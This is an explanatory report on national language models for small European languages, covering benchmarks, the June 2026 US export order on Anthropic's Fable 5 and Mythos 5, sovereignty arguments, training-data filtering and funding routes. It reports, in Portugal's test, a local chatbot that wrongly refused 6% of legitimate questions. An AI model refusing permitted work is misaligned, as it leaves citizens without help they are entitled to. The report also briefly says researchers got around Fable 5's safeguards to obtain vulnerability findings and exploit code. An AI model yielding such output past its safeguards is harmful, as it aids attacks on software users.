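Reading scanned pages is another narrow task that suits small models. The Estonian Literary Museum compared programs that turn images of typewritten Estonian into text. Aino, a model that runs on local computers, averaged 98.69 out of 100 over three measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 97.98 in one measurement. The difference is small, but it may save a museum with a large archive a lot of correction work. Using a local model also lets the museum keep the scans on its own machines.

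### Which model is better for which task?

The evidence is much better for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Better choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding grammatical errors | Encoder and frontier model about level | Weak: different sentences, and commercial models from 2025 |
| Correcting text | Unknown | No direct comparison |
| Classifying text | Encoder, if there are labelled examples | Good against other encoders, weak against frontier models |
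| Translation | Frontier model, narrowly | Fair, but from 2025 |
| Local knowledge | Frontier model, with many mistakes | Weak: few shared tests with national models |
| Reasoning | Frontier model | Strong overall, though national models have not taken the same Icelandic test |
| Long agent work | Probably frontier model | None in Icelandic or Estonian |

Correcting text is harder than finding mistakes because the model also has to produce natural wording. Frontier models' wording sometimes seems odd. Daily Baltic's *AI models overwhelmingly choose Estonia's "kuid" for "but"* (2026) describes a test in which the linguist Lydia Risberg asked three of them to fill the gap in each of ten Estonian sentences with a suitable conjunction. ChatGPT-5.5-mini chose "kuid" first in 75% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 5 in 84% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. Estonians use "aga", another word for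 "but", about two and a half times as often as "kuid".

All those sentences may be correct, so a grammar test would miss the problem. But ten sentences is a very small sample, and "kuid" may have suited some of them better. Risberg did not test a national model. One might do the same if it was trained on machine translations or a commercial model's answers.

Like Tilde, the small team at Miðeind has come close to the frontier in translation. At an international competition in 2025, its system Erlendur came third for English to Icelandic, behind a human translator and Gemini 2.5 Pro and marginally ahead of GPT-4.1. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a series of steps built around prompting large language models. Miðeind's contribution was therefore mostly in how to use such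 models for Icelandic, which costs far less than training one.

The strongest case for a national model might be its local knowledge. The merged EstLLM scored 42.9% on an Estonian trivia test, compared with 37.4% for EuroLLM and 28.9% for Meta's assistant. But all three are compact models, and even the best got more than half the questions wrong. Dorkin and colleagues did not test cultural knowledge specifically, because no established Estonian test for it existed.

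Frontier models also make up local facts. In Müürileht's *Eesti kultuur globaalpläusti ajastul* (2026), Krister Kruusmaa, one of the EstLLM researchers, retells a story about a man who asked a librarian for a book he had heard of from ChatGPT. The librarian searched the Estonian catalogue, the shelves and foreign databases and found no trace of it.

Comparing national models with frontier systems depends partly on finding affordable ways to grade their answers. Sirts's *Improving Estonian Language Capabilities in Open LLMs* cites a test with 47 Estonian questions, including one on where to find a lot of chanterelles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grades correlated with those of human judges at over 0.9. Grading with a model would make testing much cheaper, although the model could still miss errors about obscure subjects it doesn't know well.

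Language is much less of an obstacle for reasoning. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved between 81% and 93% of Icelandic competition problems. They did about 7 points worse without multiple-choice options and 17.5 points worse on problems with images, and they solved only 43% of the hardest group. Frontier models have become much better at mathematics since then. EstLLM's mathematics score came from school-level word problems in English, which are far easier than competition problems.

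None of these leaderboards tests long agent work, in which a model uses software over many steps to finish a job. The Estonian students judged conversations of only two turns. EstLLM also trained only on short stretches of text, about as much as an agent might read in a few web pages. A compact national model would probably do badly at such work, but there is no test yet of how well frontier models do it in Icelandic or Estonian.

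## What does a country gain from its own model if a foreign one is better?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both worldwide, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The order gave supporters of national models their best example yet of the danger of relying on foreign ones, although the models that an ordinary public service would use stayed available throughout.

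### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic had released the two models only three days earlier. They are the same model underneath, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China.

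The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, even for Americans. All its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

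*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, the US order was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips. It applied to allies too. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost its access without notice.

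European governments responded by both asking for access and promising independence. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said such export controls "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). At the G7 summit a few days later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to the German broadcaster DW. He also used the summit to look for a way to get the American models to "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*).

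Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 26 June. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. In return, the company promised to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

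No national model could have replaced what Europeans lost in those weeks. Mythos 5 was valuable because it found software flaws better than any other model, and compact national models are far behind the frontier even on easier tasks. The order would not have affected a ministry whose chatbot ran on Opus 4.8, but it does show that Washington can cut off access to an American model within hours, even for allies.

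### Keeping a service running

A model on a country's own machines keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws, as suppliers of ordinary software have done before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites two cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under US sanctions since 2025, can no longer use American digital services. The council considers a large or long cut-off of office software or cloud storage unlikely, but a real risk.

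Lu and colleagues add that a country may have to run its services on an isolated network during a cyber-attack or disaster. A commercial supplier may also raise its prices or retire a model that a ministry has built its software around.

A country that hosts the computers can still lose access to a service if an American company operates it. The French council says keeping data and computing in France might help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from cutting off American services.

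A country that worries mainly about interruptions can use the better foreign model every day and keep its own weaker model in reserve. The reserve only has to be good enough for the weeks that an interruption lasts. Staff would need to switch to it regularly, though, to check that it will work when an interruption starts.

### Keeping citizens' data at home

People who ask a government chatbot for help may reveal an illness, a debt or a divorce. If the chatbot runs on a foreign company's service, their questions leave the government's network, and often the country.

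The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to provide data they store abroad. US authorities could therefore obtain Estonian records from an American company even if it stored them in a data centre in Tallinn. The think tank Chatham House describes growing concern about the law, even among US allies.

This is a good argument for running a model locally, whoever trained it. A ministry that downloads Llama and runs it on its own server sends Meta nothing. A government can also buy a model and run it in an environment it controls. Lu and colleagues give the example of SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, which analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with a purchased model and a private database.

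### Choosing what the model learns

Tilde's model is the clearest example of control over content, because the company chose all its training text. Bergmanis and colleagues wanted to keep out Russian state propaganda, which the Pravda network and others publish in huge quantities. They first filtered out websites on ban lists, including one from Latvia's media regulator, but still found Russian texts with strong anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian messages in what was left.

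They then sorted the Russian documents by topic with Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that needs no labels or definitions. The program finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and treats each document as a mixture of those groups. "Front", "missile" and "army" might form one group, and "flour", "oven" and "sugar" another. The team used the program to produce 200 clusters, then read the typical words of each. They deleted the clusters whose words related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

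If those documents were of average length, the team deleted about 4 billion tokens, more than twice all the Icelandic text it had.

Critics could object that this filtering is political too. The method selects text by subject, not accuracy. An independent Russian journalist's account of the war uses many of the same words as the propaganda, so the method would remove it too. It would also remove a historian's article or advice for gay teenagers. Bergmanis and colleagues give no estimate of how much harmless text they lost. The loss could matter in Latvia, where many people speak Russian as their first language and may ask the model about these subjects.

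A government could use the same method to remove its opponents' writing. Lu and colleagues say that a country with its own model can keep the model's values in line with "national norms", which sounds much less harmless in a dictatorship than in Switzerland. Chatham House warns that governments can use sovereign AI for repression and surveillance.

Tilde's defenders can reply that leaving the text in is also a choice. The Pravda network publishes text intended for the training data of language models, so a developer who doesn't filter it out helps the network succeed. Foreign companies also make such decisions. During the 2024 US election campaign, OpenAI had its own rules about which sources of political information to promote. Tilde, a private company, described its filter publicly, so Latvians can debate it. The filter also applied only to Russian text, so the model could still learn about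 the war from text in Latvian, Ukrainian or English.

The filter seems defensible but crude. A better version would have Russian speakers read a sample from each deleted cluster and report how much of it was propaganda.

This argument for control depends more than the others on training a model from scratch, because a team that adapts Llama cannot choose the text Meta trained it on.

### Expertise and bargaining power

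Singapore started its SEA-LION models mainly to learn how to build them. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, say that worries about sending sensitive data to foreign companies came second. The first version, in 2023, was two small models trained from scratch. For the second, the team adapted open models instead. For the fourth, it cut the largest size from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run. Both decisions drew on experience with the previous version.

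Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" for what a country loses by putting off such work. Chips get cheaper while a country waits, but its engineers learn to clean text and fix a failing training run only by doing it. Engineers with these skills can also test foreign models and tell a minister when a supplier is exaggerating. This expertise may be the best reason for a small country to train a model, and gaining it doesn't require an expensive one. Adapting an existing model teaches most of the same skills, and the final run for one such adaptation, EstLLM, cost a few thousand dollars in computing. But a team of ten can lose much of its knowledge when one or two people leave.

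Bargaining power is a less convincing benefit, because a supplier has reason to offer better terms only if the customer has a real alternative. A compact national model should be a real alternative for simple work such as sorting letters, but not for finding software flaws, where Anthropic would know that Estonia had nothing comparable.

European researchers disagreed about this after the June order, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy. Röttger's plan looks more realistic for the most advanced models,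 but a country of a million people would have to rely on the EU to make such threats. Even Britain, with a far larger economy than Estonia's, had no success in June.

### Portugal's test of a locally run service

Most of these arguments assume that a locally run model works well enough. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon tested this assumption in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, presented at the language resources conference LREC. Since January 2025, a chatbot provided by a large technology company has answered questions about more than 2,300 public services on Portugal's government portal, gov.pt. The researchers built a rival chatbot that used the same web pages but ran on their own machines.

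Their system works by retrieval. When someone asks a question, a search program first looks for matching page titles, and the model uses these to determine whether the question is about public services. If it is, the program finds up to three relevant pages and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer based on the pages, so it does not need to have learned Portuguese administrative law in training.

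The main model was Gervásio, which the Lisbon group had made by further training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on Portuguese. They compressed it to four bits per parameter, or about 35 gigabytes in total, small enough to fit on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

The test used 146 questions, each of which also had a wordier version. One question was how to report an archaeological find, and its wordier version begins with a person out for a stroll. The site had no answer to 21 of the questions, such as how to get a refund for a tarot reading. Another model, the ordinary Llama 3.3, scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the correct one.

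| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio, 70 billion parameters, with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio, 70 billion, alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio, 8 billion, with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, alone | 2.54 | 2.35 |

The local system and the commercial chatbot performed about equally well. The local system was too cautious and refused 6% of the questions it should have answered because it misclassified them as off-topic. On a separate set of 61 improper requests, it refused all but one, while the commercial chatbot refused them all.

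The result is encouraging, but the judge was the model Gervásio is derived from, which may have helped Gervásio. The researchers collected the commercial chatbot's answers in October 2025, and the company may have improved the chatbot since.

Branco and colleagues also did not test ordinary Llama with retrieval, the comparison that would be most useful to a country deciding whether to train a model. Retrieval raised the large Gervásio's score by 0.61 points on short questions, while Portuguese training had raised Llama's by only 0.24. If retrieval helped ordinary Llama as much as it helped Gervásio, Llama would have scored about 3.9, close to the commercial chatbot, without the Portuguese training.

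Model size mattered a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter Gervásio did worse when given the right pages than the large one did without them. EstLLM, which also has 8 billion parameters, is a different model in a different language, but Estonia should not assume that a small model can run a service like this.

Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but don't say what it costs. It ran on one machine with ten Nvidia L40 graphics cards. The large model typically took 23 seconds to write 100 tokens, or a few sentences, when 100 people used it at once, and a minute when 500 did. The small model took one second with 100 people and about nine seconds with 500.

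### The buy-or-build framework, applied to one service

In their February 2026 guide to such decisions, Lu and colleagues advise a government to start with the model's intended use and work out what the model must be able to do, whether people will choose to use it, and who will maintain it in three years. The government should then compare its options, from paying a foreign company per request to training a model from scratch, on seven considerations. The guide doesn't weight these considerations, so two governments could apply it to the same facts and decide differently.

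Suppose that a country the size of Estonia wants a chatbot like Portugal's, which answers questions about benefits, permits and taxes.

| Consideration | What it means for this chatbot |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | It should survive a supplier's withdrawal, which favors a model on the state's own machines |
| Privacy and security | Questions can be intimate, which also favors the state's machines |
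| Cost | Owning machines pays off only if many people use the chatbot |
| Economic development | Little effect, since the work would employ only a few people |
| Skills and infrastructure | The state needs people who can run a model, but not people who can pretrain one |
| National context | The model must write correct Estonian, while official pages can supply the law |
| Change over time | The state should review its choice when a better open model appears or a supplier changes its terms |

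The Portuguese measurements allow a rough estimate of the computing power needed. If each of a million residents asks five questions a year and a tenth of each day's questions come in the busiest hour, the chatbot gets a question every 2.6 seconds during that hour. An Estonian answer of 150 words is about 340 Llama tokens. At the speed measured in Portugal with 100 users, the large model would take 78 seconds to write it, so about 30 people would be waiting at any moment in the busiest hour. One machine like the one in Lisbon could handle that, though over a minute is a long wait.

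Renting ten processors would cost about $175,000 a year at $2 an hour each, which is the price of the much faster H100. L40s should cost less, so each question would cost at most 3.5 cents, excluding staff. If residents asked a tenth as many questions, each would cost up to 35 cents, and paying a commercial supplier per request would probably be cheaper.

A much smaller system may be enough for a narrower service. Tlaxcala, a Mexican state with about as many people as Estonia, has an assistant that runs on one server without large graphics cards, using models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) describes the assistant, which covers 1,143 state records and can ask the user to clarify a vague question or decline to answer. The assistant handles far less traffic than Portugal's system was built for.

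For questions about benefits, retrieval matters more than the choice of model, because a wrong answer can cost someone money. Lu and colleagues report that New York City spent over $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest that a reliable purchased model with controlled retrieval may be safer than a weak domestic one.

These considerations suggest that the Estonian chatbot should use an open-weight model on the state's own machines, with official pages to draw on, but they don't show whether that model should be EstLLM, ordinary Llama or Gemma. To find out, the state could write a few hundred real questions, as the Lisbon group did, and have officials mark each model's answers. A national model would be justified only if its answers were better.

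### The case against

A country that trains its own model removes one foreign dependency, but critics point out that the chips and starting models are still foreign. Gervásio was built on an American model and ran on American graphics cards, and even Tilde used chips from AMD, also an American company. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan (2026) cites in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

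A country with its own model still depends on foreign chips, but losing that supply would affect it more slowly than losing access to a foreign model. The US government stopped Fable 5 in an evening. If it banned chip exports to Estonia, the chips already there would keep working for years, as would any model already on them. Estonia would have time to find another supplier or reach an agreement.

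A harder objection is that a free, downloadable open-weight model gives a country most of this protection. Nobody can switch it off remotely, and it keeps citizens' data in the country as well as a national model does. Gordon (2026) suggests in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* that countries can combine models and chips from different sources, helped by the strong Chinese models that anyone can download. EstLLM is better at Estonian than the Llama model it came from, but it gives Estonia no more control over continuity or privacy.

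The usual reply is that new open models may stop being available. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing them, and the French council sees growing distrust of open models in Washington. This is a serious risk, but it threatens most national models too, since they are adapted from the same releases. It is a reason to keep training some base models in Europe, though not necessarily one in every country.

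A national model may also go unused. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of the market for models that businesses access online, and they warn that a government's model must compete with these companies' models for people's attention. An unused model wastes money, and it could also fail to keep data in the country. A civil servant who finds the official assistant too weak may paste a citizen's letter into a foreign commercial chatbot.

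Supporters reply that most government work doesn't need the strongest model. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000, made this argument to Gordon, though he also hopes to sell such models to governments. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who doesn't sell models, made a similar case to Nolan. She favors smaller, more efficient European models and doubts that a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. For small languages, however, the gap is often much wider.

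A country whose model is weaker than foreign ones does better to put it inside a particular service. Someone renewing a passport on a government website does not compare chatbots first, and will be satisfied if the answer is right. Switzerland and Singapore have not made their own models compulsory, and use commercial and open models alongside them.

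## Who pays, and on what terms?

Developers of most European national models get computing time for free, but they still need money for salaries, text and running the finished model. That money comes from ministries, research agencies, EU funds and sometimes private foundations, nearly always for a fixed period.

### Getting time on a supercomputer

EuroHPC shares time on its supercomputers with the countries that help pay for them. It allocates between 35% and 50% of each machine's capacity, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and the countries keep the rest.

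A university or public body that wants to train a language model can apply for some of EuroHPC's share of computing time through the AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects call. The steps below come from EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) and *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from the Czech national supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations.

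1. The team tries out its code on the machine. EuroHPC gives small awards for this and decides on them within three weeks.
2. The team applies online by one of six deadlines a year.
3. The proposal goes through a technical review, and outside experts judge it for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for quality of implementation.
4. A successful team gets its hours within a month of the deadline and has six months to use them.
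5. The team then sends in a report, credits EuroHPC in its publications and helps publicise the results.

Awards in this call range from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours, according to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. On LUMI and Leonardo, each node used for AI holds four AI chips, so the largest award equals 360,000 chip-hours.

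Awards in that range suit projects that adapt an existing model. All the experiments behind EstLLM took about 12,500 node-hours, which is less than the smallest award. Tilde trained its model from scratch, which took at least 187,500 node-hours, about twice the largest award.

Larger projects have to use EuroHPC's Regular or Extreme Scale calls, which both give a team twelve months of access. A decision can take four months for Regular and six for Extreme Scale, and each call has only two deadlines a year. A team that applies for Extreme Scale in October may not hear until April, and a better base model may have come out by then.

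A country can also allocate its own share of a supercomputer. Ten countries hold half of LUMI in proportion to their contributions, and each allocates its part under its own rules, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*. Sweden contributed about 3.5% of the funding and has a matching share, according to *LUMI Sweden*, a page from NAISS, the country's academic supercomputing body. National shares can support very large projects. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a joint European project to build open models, announced that it had won 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI through a Finnish call.

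Estonia is one of the ten countries in the LUMI consortium, so the EstLLM team could use the supercomputer without entering a European competition. Latvia is not a member, so Tilde had to win its computing time on LUMI through a EuroHPC competition.

Norway is paying €20.4 million for just over 3% of LUMI-AI, a supercomputer due to start operating in the second half of 2027, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). That is about as much as Norway pays its newspapers for training text over five years. The share will provide more computing power than Norway's largest supercomputer, but it will serve all kinds of Norwegian research, public administration and business, not just language models.

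Estonia is also one of the six countries behind LUMI-AI, according to *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (University of Tartu HPC Center, 2026). Iceland and Sweden helped pay for LUMI but are not among the six, so their researchers will presumably have to compete for EuroHPC's half of the new machine.

Companies can get computing time faster through an AI Factory, a centre built around a supercomputer that also offers expert help. Its industrial awards are free for small firms and startups, while larger companies pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*.

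| Route | Open to | Size of award | Time to use it | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU research projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month |
| Extreme Scale | Projects with very large needs | Very large | 12 months | Up to 6 months |
| National share | Researchers and companies in the countries that helped pay | Each country decides | Each country decides | Each country decides |
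| AI Factory: Playground | Companies | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| AI Factory: Fast Lane | Companies | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| AI Factory: Large Scale | Companies | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3–12 months | 2 weeks |

The differences favor companies. A startup can get up to 2.4 million GPU-hours in one award, nearly seven times the most a university can get from AI for Science, and it hears back within weeks. Universities cannot use the industrial awards. But EuroHPC limits these awards to 30% of its total time, according to a presentation from the ADR Association (2025), so few firms can expect the maximum.

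None of these routes pays for salaries, newspaper licences or human judges. They are also a poor way to run a public chatbot, because a supercomputer works through a queue of jobs and a chatbot has to answer at once, every day, for years.

Free computing therefore matters less to a small adaptation project, where salaries are the larger expense, than to a team that trains from scratch.

### A contest with four winners

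The Large AI Grand Challenge offered some cash as well. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that runs innovation contests, launched it in November 2023 with the European Commission and EuroHPC. It drew 94 proposals from startups and other small firms. In June 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, presented the prizes to four of them, whose plans LUMI describes:

- **Tilde** (Latvia) proposed a model for the Baltic and Slavic languages.
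- **Unbabel** (Portugal) combines AI with human translators and works in all 24 official EU languages.
- **Lingua Custodia** (France) processes documents for the finance industry.
- **Textgain** (Belgium) analyses text, particularly hate speech.

The four winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers, or €250,000 and 2 million hours each. They had 12 months to use the computing time. The fifth-ranked company, Multiverse Computing of Spain, later got funding and 800,000 hours on a Spanish supercomputer, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

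Each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, then either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. A company could therefore publish its findings and keep the model private, but Tilde published both.

Tilde's model has exactly 30 billion parameters, probably because of the contest rule, though Bergmanis and colleagues do not give that reason. The rule probably made the model harder for later users to run, since a model of that size takes up 60 gigabytes in the usual format. A Latvian town council with one good graphics card could run an 8-billion-parameter model but would have to compress Tilde's heavily to run it.

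At rental prices, the computing hours were worth several times the cash. If the prize and the paper use the same measure of hours, Tilde had about half a million hours left after its final run, far too few for a second full run to test its schedule for mixing languages.

The €250,000 was a small budget. The paper on Tilde's model has eight authors, and splitting the money equally among them would have given each about €31,000 for one year, including taxes and office costs, with nothing left for the language editors.

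Tilde therefore needed other funders. Bergmanis and colleagues thank three besides the contest:

- FFplus, a EuroHPC-funded programme, which supported a study of a search and question-answering system that firms can run on their own machines
- EuroHPC, for a computing award on LUMI
- Latvia's part of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, through a scheme for research in private companies

The model still could not follow instructions in general. To teach it to translate, summarise and answer questions, Tilde won a further 35,000 node-hours on LUMI for June 2025 to May 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *TildeLM Instruct*). That equals 140,000 chip-hours, or roughly a tenth of what pretraining took.

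A firm like Tilde would find it easier to get computing time now. The largest AI Factory award offers more hours than the contest did, and companies can apply twice a month instead of once, but the award doesn't include the €250,000 that came with the contest.

### Slovenia's seven months

Slovenia's national model, GaMS, depends on one computing award at a time. Marko Robnik-Šikonja's group at the University of Ljubljana won 40,000 node-hours on the Leonardo supercomputer, to use between December 2025 and June 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Slovene Sovereign AI*, the group planned to build the next generation of GaMS by training Google's Gemma 3 on more than 100 billion tokens and then on over 300,000 examples of good answers. Nvidia provided technical support.

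The award comes to 160,000 chip-hours, worth about $240,000 at $1.50 an hour. Adapting the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens would take about 36,000 chip-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. The remaining hours would have to cover tests and mistakes. The Estonian team used over nine times as many hours in total as in its final run, and at that ratio Slovenia would have needed about twice what it got.

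Tilde found only 16.7 billion tokens of Slovene, so the 100 billion tokens must include other languages, repeated text or sources that Tilde did not have.

The group would also have had to apply by the 30 April deadline to keep using the machine without a break after June. By then it had used the machine for about five months and might not have had a finished model to show. If it waited for the 30 June deadline, the new hours could have arrived as late as the end of July. A month's gap does little harm to a professor with a permanent post, but it could be a problem for an engineer whose contract ends with the project.

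EuroHPC does not offer awards that renew automatically for as long as a country wants to keep its model current. The Ljubljana group intends others to adapt GaMS for their own purposes, but for each new generation of the model it will have to win another EuroHPC award or find computing elsewhere.

### Sweden's first model

Sweden started earlier than most. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, built GPT-SW3 with the research institute RISE and the research programme WASP. The models cover Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English, and range from 126 million to 40 billion parameters. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, funded the work, and the team trained the models from scratch on 160 processors of the Berzelius supercomputer in Linköping.

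In *GPT-SW3*, Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) estimate that training took about 560,000 GPU-hours, a figure they call rough and probably a little high. At $1.50 an hour, that is about $840,000. The largest GPT-SW3 model predicted Swedish text slightly better than Falcon, an open model of the same size trained mostly on English.

GPT-SW3's developers wrote that limited money and computing power had constrained them, and that the usual tiers for awarding computing time may not suit a project this large. They also acknowledged that big companies' models often handled the Nordic languages better. They said they built GPT-SW3 mainly to give Nordic researchers full access to the model's parameters.

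AI Sweden first gave the models to selected Nordic organisations for about six months, then released them openly in the autumn of 2023. Vinnova paid a further 6.1 million kronor (over half a million euros) for public bodies and companies to try them on real work, such as summarising and sorting documents, between September 2022 and September 2024. Several found possible uses but also ran into legal obstacles, technical constraints and weaker performance than other models, according to the project's own summary in Vinnova's *GPT-SW3*.

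By then, AI Sweden had announced a successor. In December 2023 it planned a family of models that could also handle images and sound, the largest with at least 100 billion parameters, and aimed to finish training by the end of 2024. AI Sweden's *Significant new initiatives to propel Sweden's AI development* (2023) names Vinnova as the funder of the first phase, which covered data collection until the summer of 2024, but names no funder for the training itself.

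PDC, a supercomputing centre in Stockholm, reports that the team used its machine that summer to prepare text for the new model, but the large model seems never to have appeared. Two years after GPT-SW3, AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) described the language team's work on four EU projects, including OpenEuroLLM, and an assistant for Swedish public servants, rather than the large model.

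The language team kept much of its expertise, even as GPT-SW3 became outdated. Magnus Sahlgren, who led the team when the model came out, was still there in late 2025 as its head of research. The team had found new funding by working on models for the whole of Europe.

### Sweden's second model

On 20 February 2026, Sweden began another attempt to build its own language model, this time with a private foundation as the main funder. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation gives away about 2.5 billion kronor a year, mostly for basic research. Its largest programme, WASP, will put up to 30 million kronor (about €2.8 million) into the model, and total funding may reach 40 million, according to the foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model* (2026). The foundation also paid for Berzelius, the supercomputer the project will use. The prime minister and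 two other ministers attended the announcement.

If a researcher costs about a million kronor a year, 30 million would pay 15 people for the project's two years. That is enough for a serious adaptation, which is all the team is attempting. Unlike GPT-SW3, the new models build on existing open European ones, according to WASP's *SE.LLMA*, which sets out the project's rules. The researchers will start with a small model and move on to larger ones.

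Book publishers, authors and news companies are "co-funding" the project by contributing text rather than money. They keep their copyright, and the researchers may use the text only to train Swedish models within this project. The government will add public documents, according to NAISS (2026).

Norway agreed to pay its newspapers about €4 million a year for their content. Sweden gets edited books as well as news, apparently without a fee, but only for a research project. Anyone who later wants to use the Swedish model commercially may have to pay the rights-holders, and the project has not yet worked out the licences for this.

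The foundation hopes that government agencies and media companies will eventually rely on the model. For now, it has funded two years of research. If a new team takes over in 2028, it may have to ask every publisher for its text again, because WASP has promised not to pass the text on to other projects.

The Swedish state is also spending money, separate from the foundation's. Hillgren reports in *Språkbanken and the National Library of Sweden collaborate on the AI models* that the National Library of Sweden is getting 30 million kronor for storage and computing and another 10 million to help set up an AI lab for the public sector. The library will use the money to develop language models for research with the University of Gothenburg.

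### Public money by country

Governments announce spending on "language" and "AI" under many headings, and totals for different things can look comparable when they are not. The table separates spending on text and tools, on models, and on computing. The last column gives each sum per speaker for Estonian and Lithuanian, and per head of the country's population for the rest.

| Country | Public money | What it pays for | Basis for the figure | Per person |
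|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text and language tools** | | | | |
| Slovakia | €313,000–320,000 a year | National corpus | Contract | €0.06 a year |
| Estonia | About €1 million a year | Language resources | Second-hand | €0.77 a year |
| Norway | 45 million kroner (€4.2 million) a year | Newspaper text for training | Published terms of the contract | €0.75 a year |
| Lithuania | Over €12 million, in one call | AI tools and resources for Lithuanian | Second-hand | €2.35 in total |
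| Spain | €1 billion over five years | Languages of Spain, including business aims | Second-hand | €4 a year |
| **Models** | | | | |
| Portugal | €5.5 million | Amália | University leading the project | €0.50 in total |
| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) | A model to match the frontier | Budget request | Nearly $70 in total |
| **Computing** | | | | |
| Estonia | €3.2 million | AI training capacity for all purposes | University computing centre | €2.50 in total |
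| Sweden | 30 million kronor (€2.8 million) | National Library's storage and computing | University news page | €0.26 in total |

The Estonian figure for language resources may be much too low. It comes from Kayser-Bril, whose figure for Slovakia was only about a tenth of the sum in the Slovak contracts. The Estonian figure may also leave out some institutions' contributions.

Lithuania's economy ministry announced a €12 million call for proposals in May 2024, according to Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik. The call is meant to produce resources for training specialised models, for example to detect disinformation or judge the mood of online discussion, rather than to fund a national chatbot. Kayser-Bril says Lithuania has invested almost €10 million in language resources, which may be partly the same money.

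Any comparison with Estonia depends on the call's length. If its funding were spread over three years, it would come to about €0.78 a year for each of 5.1 million speakers, almost the same as Estonia spends. But Lithuania has only about 2.9 million residents, and the amount per resident would be nearly twice as high.

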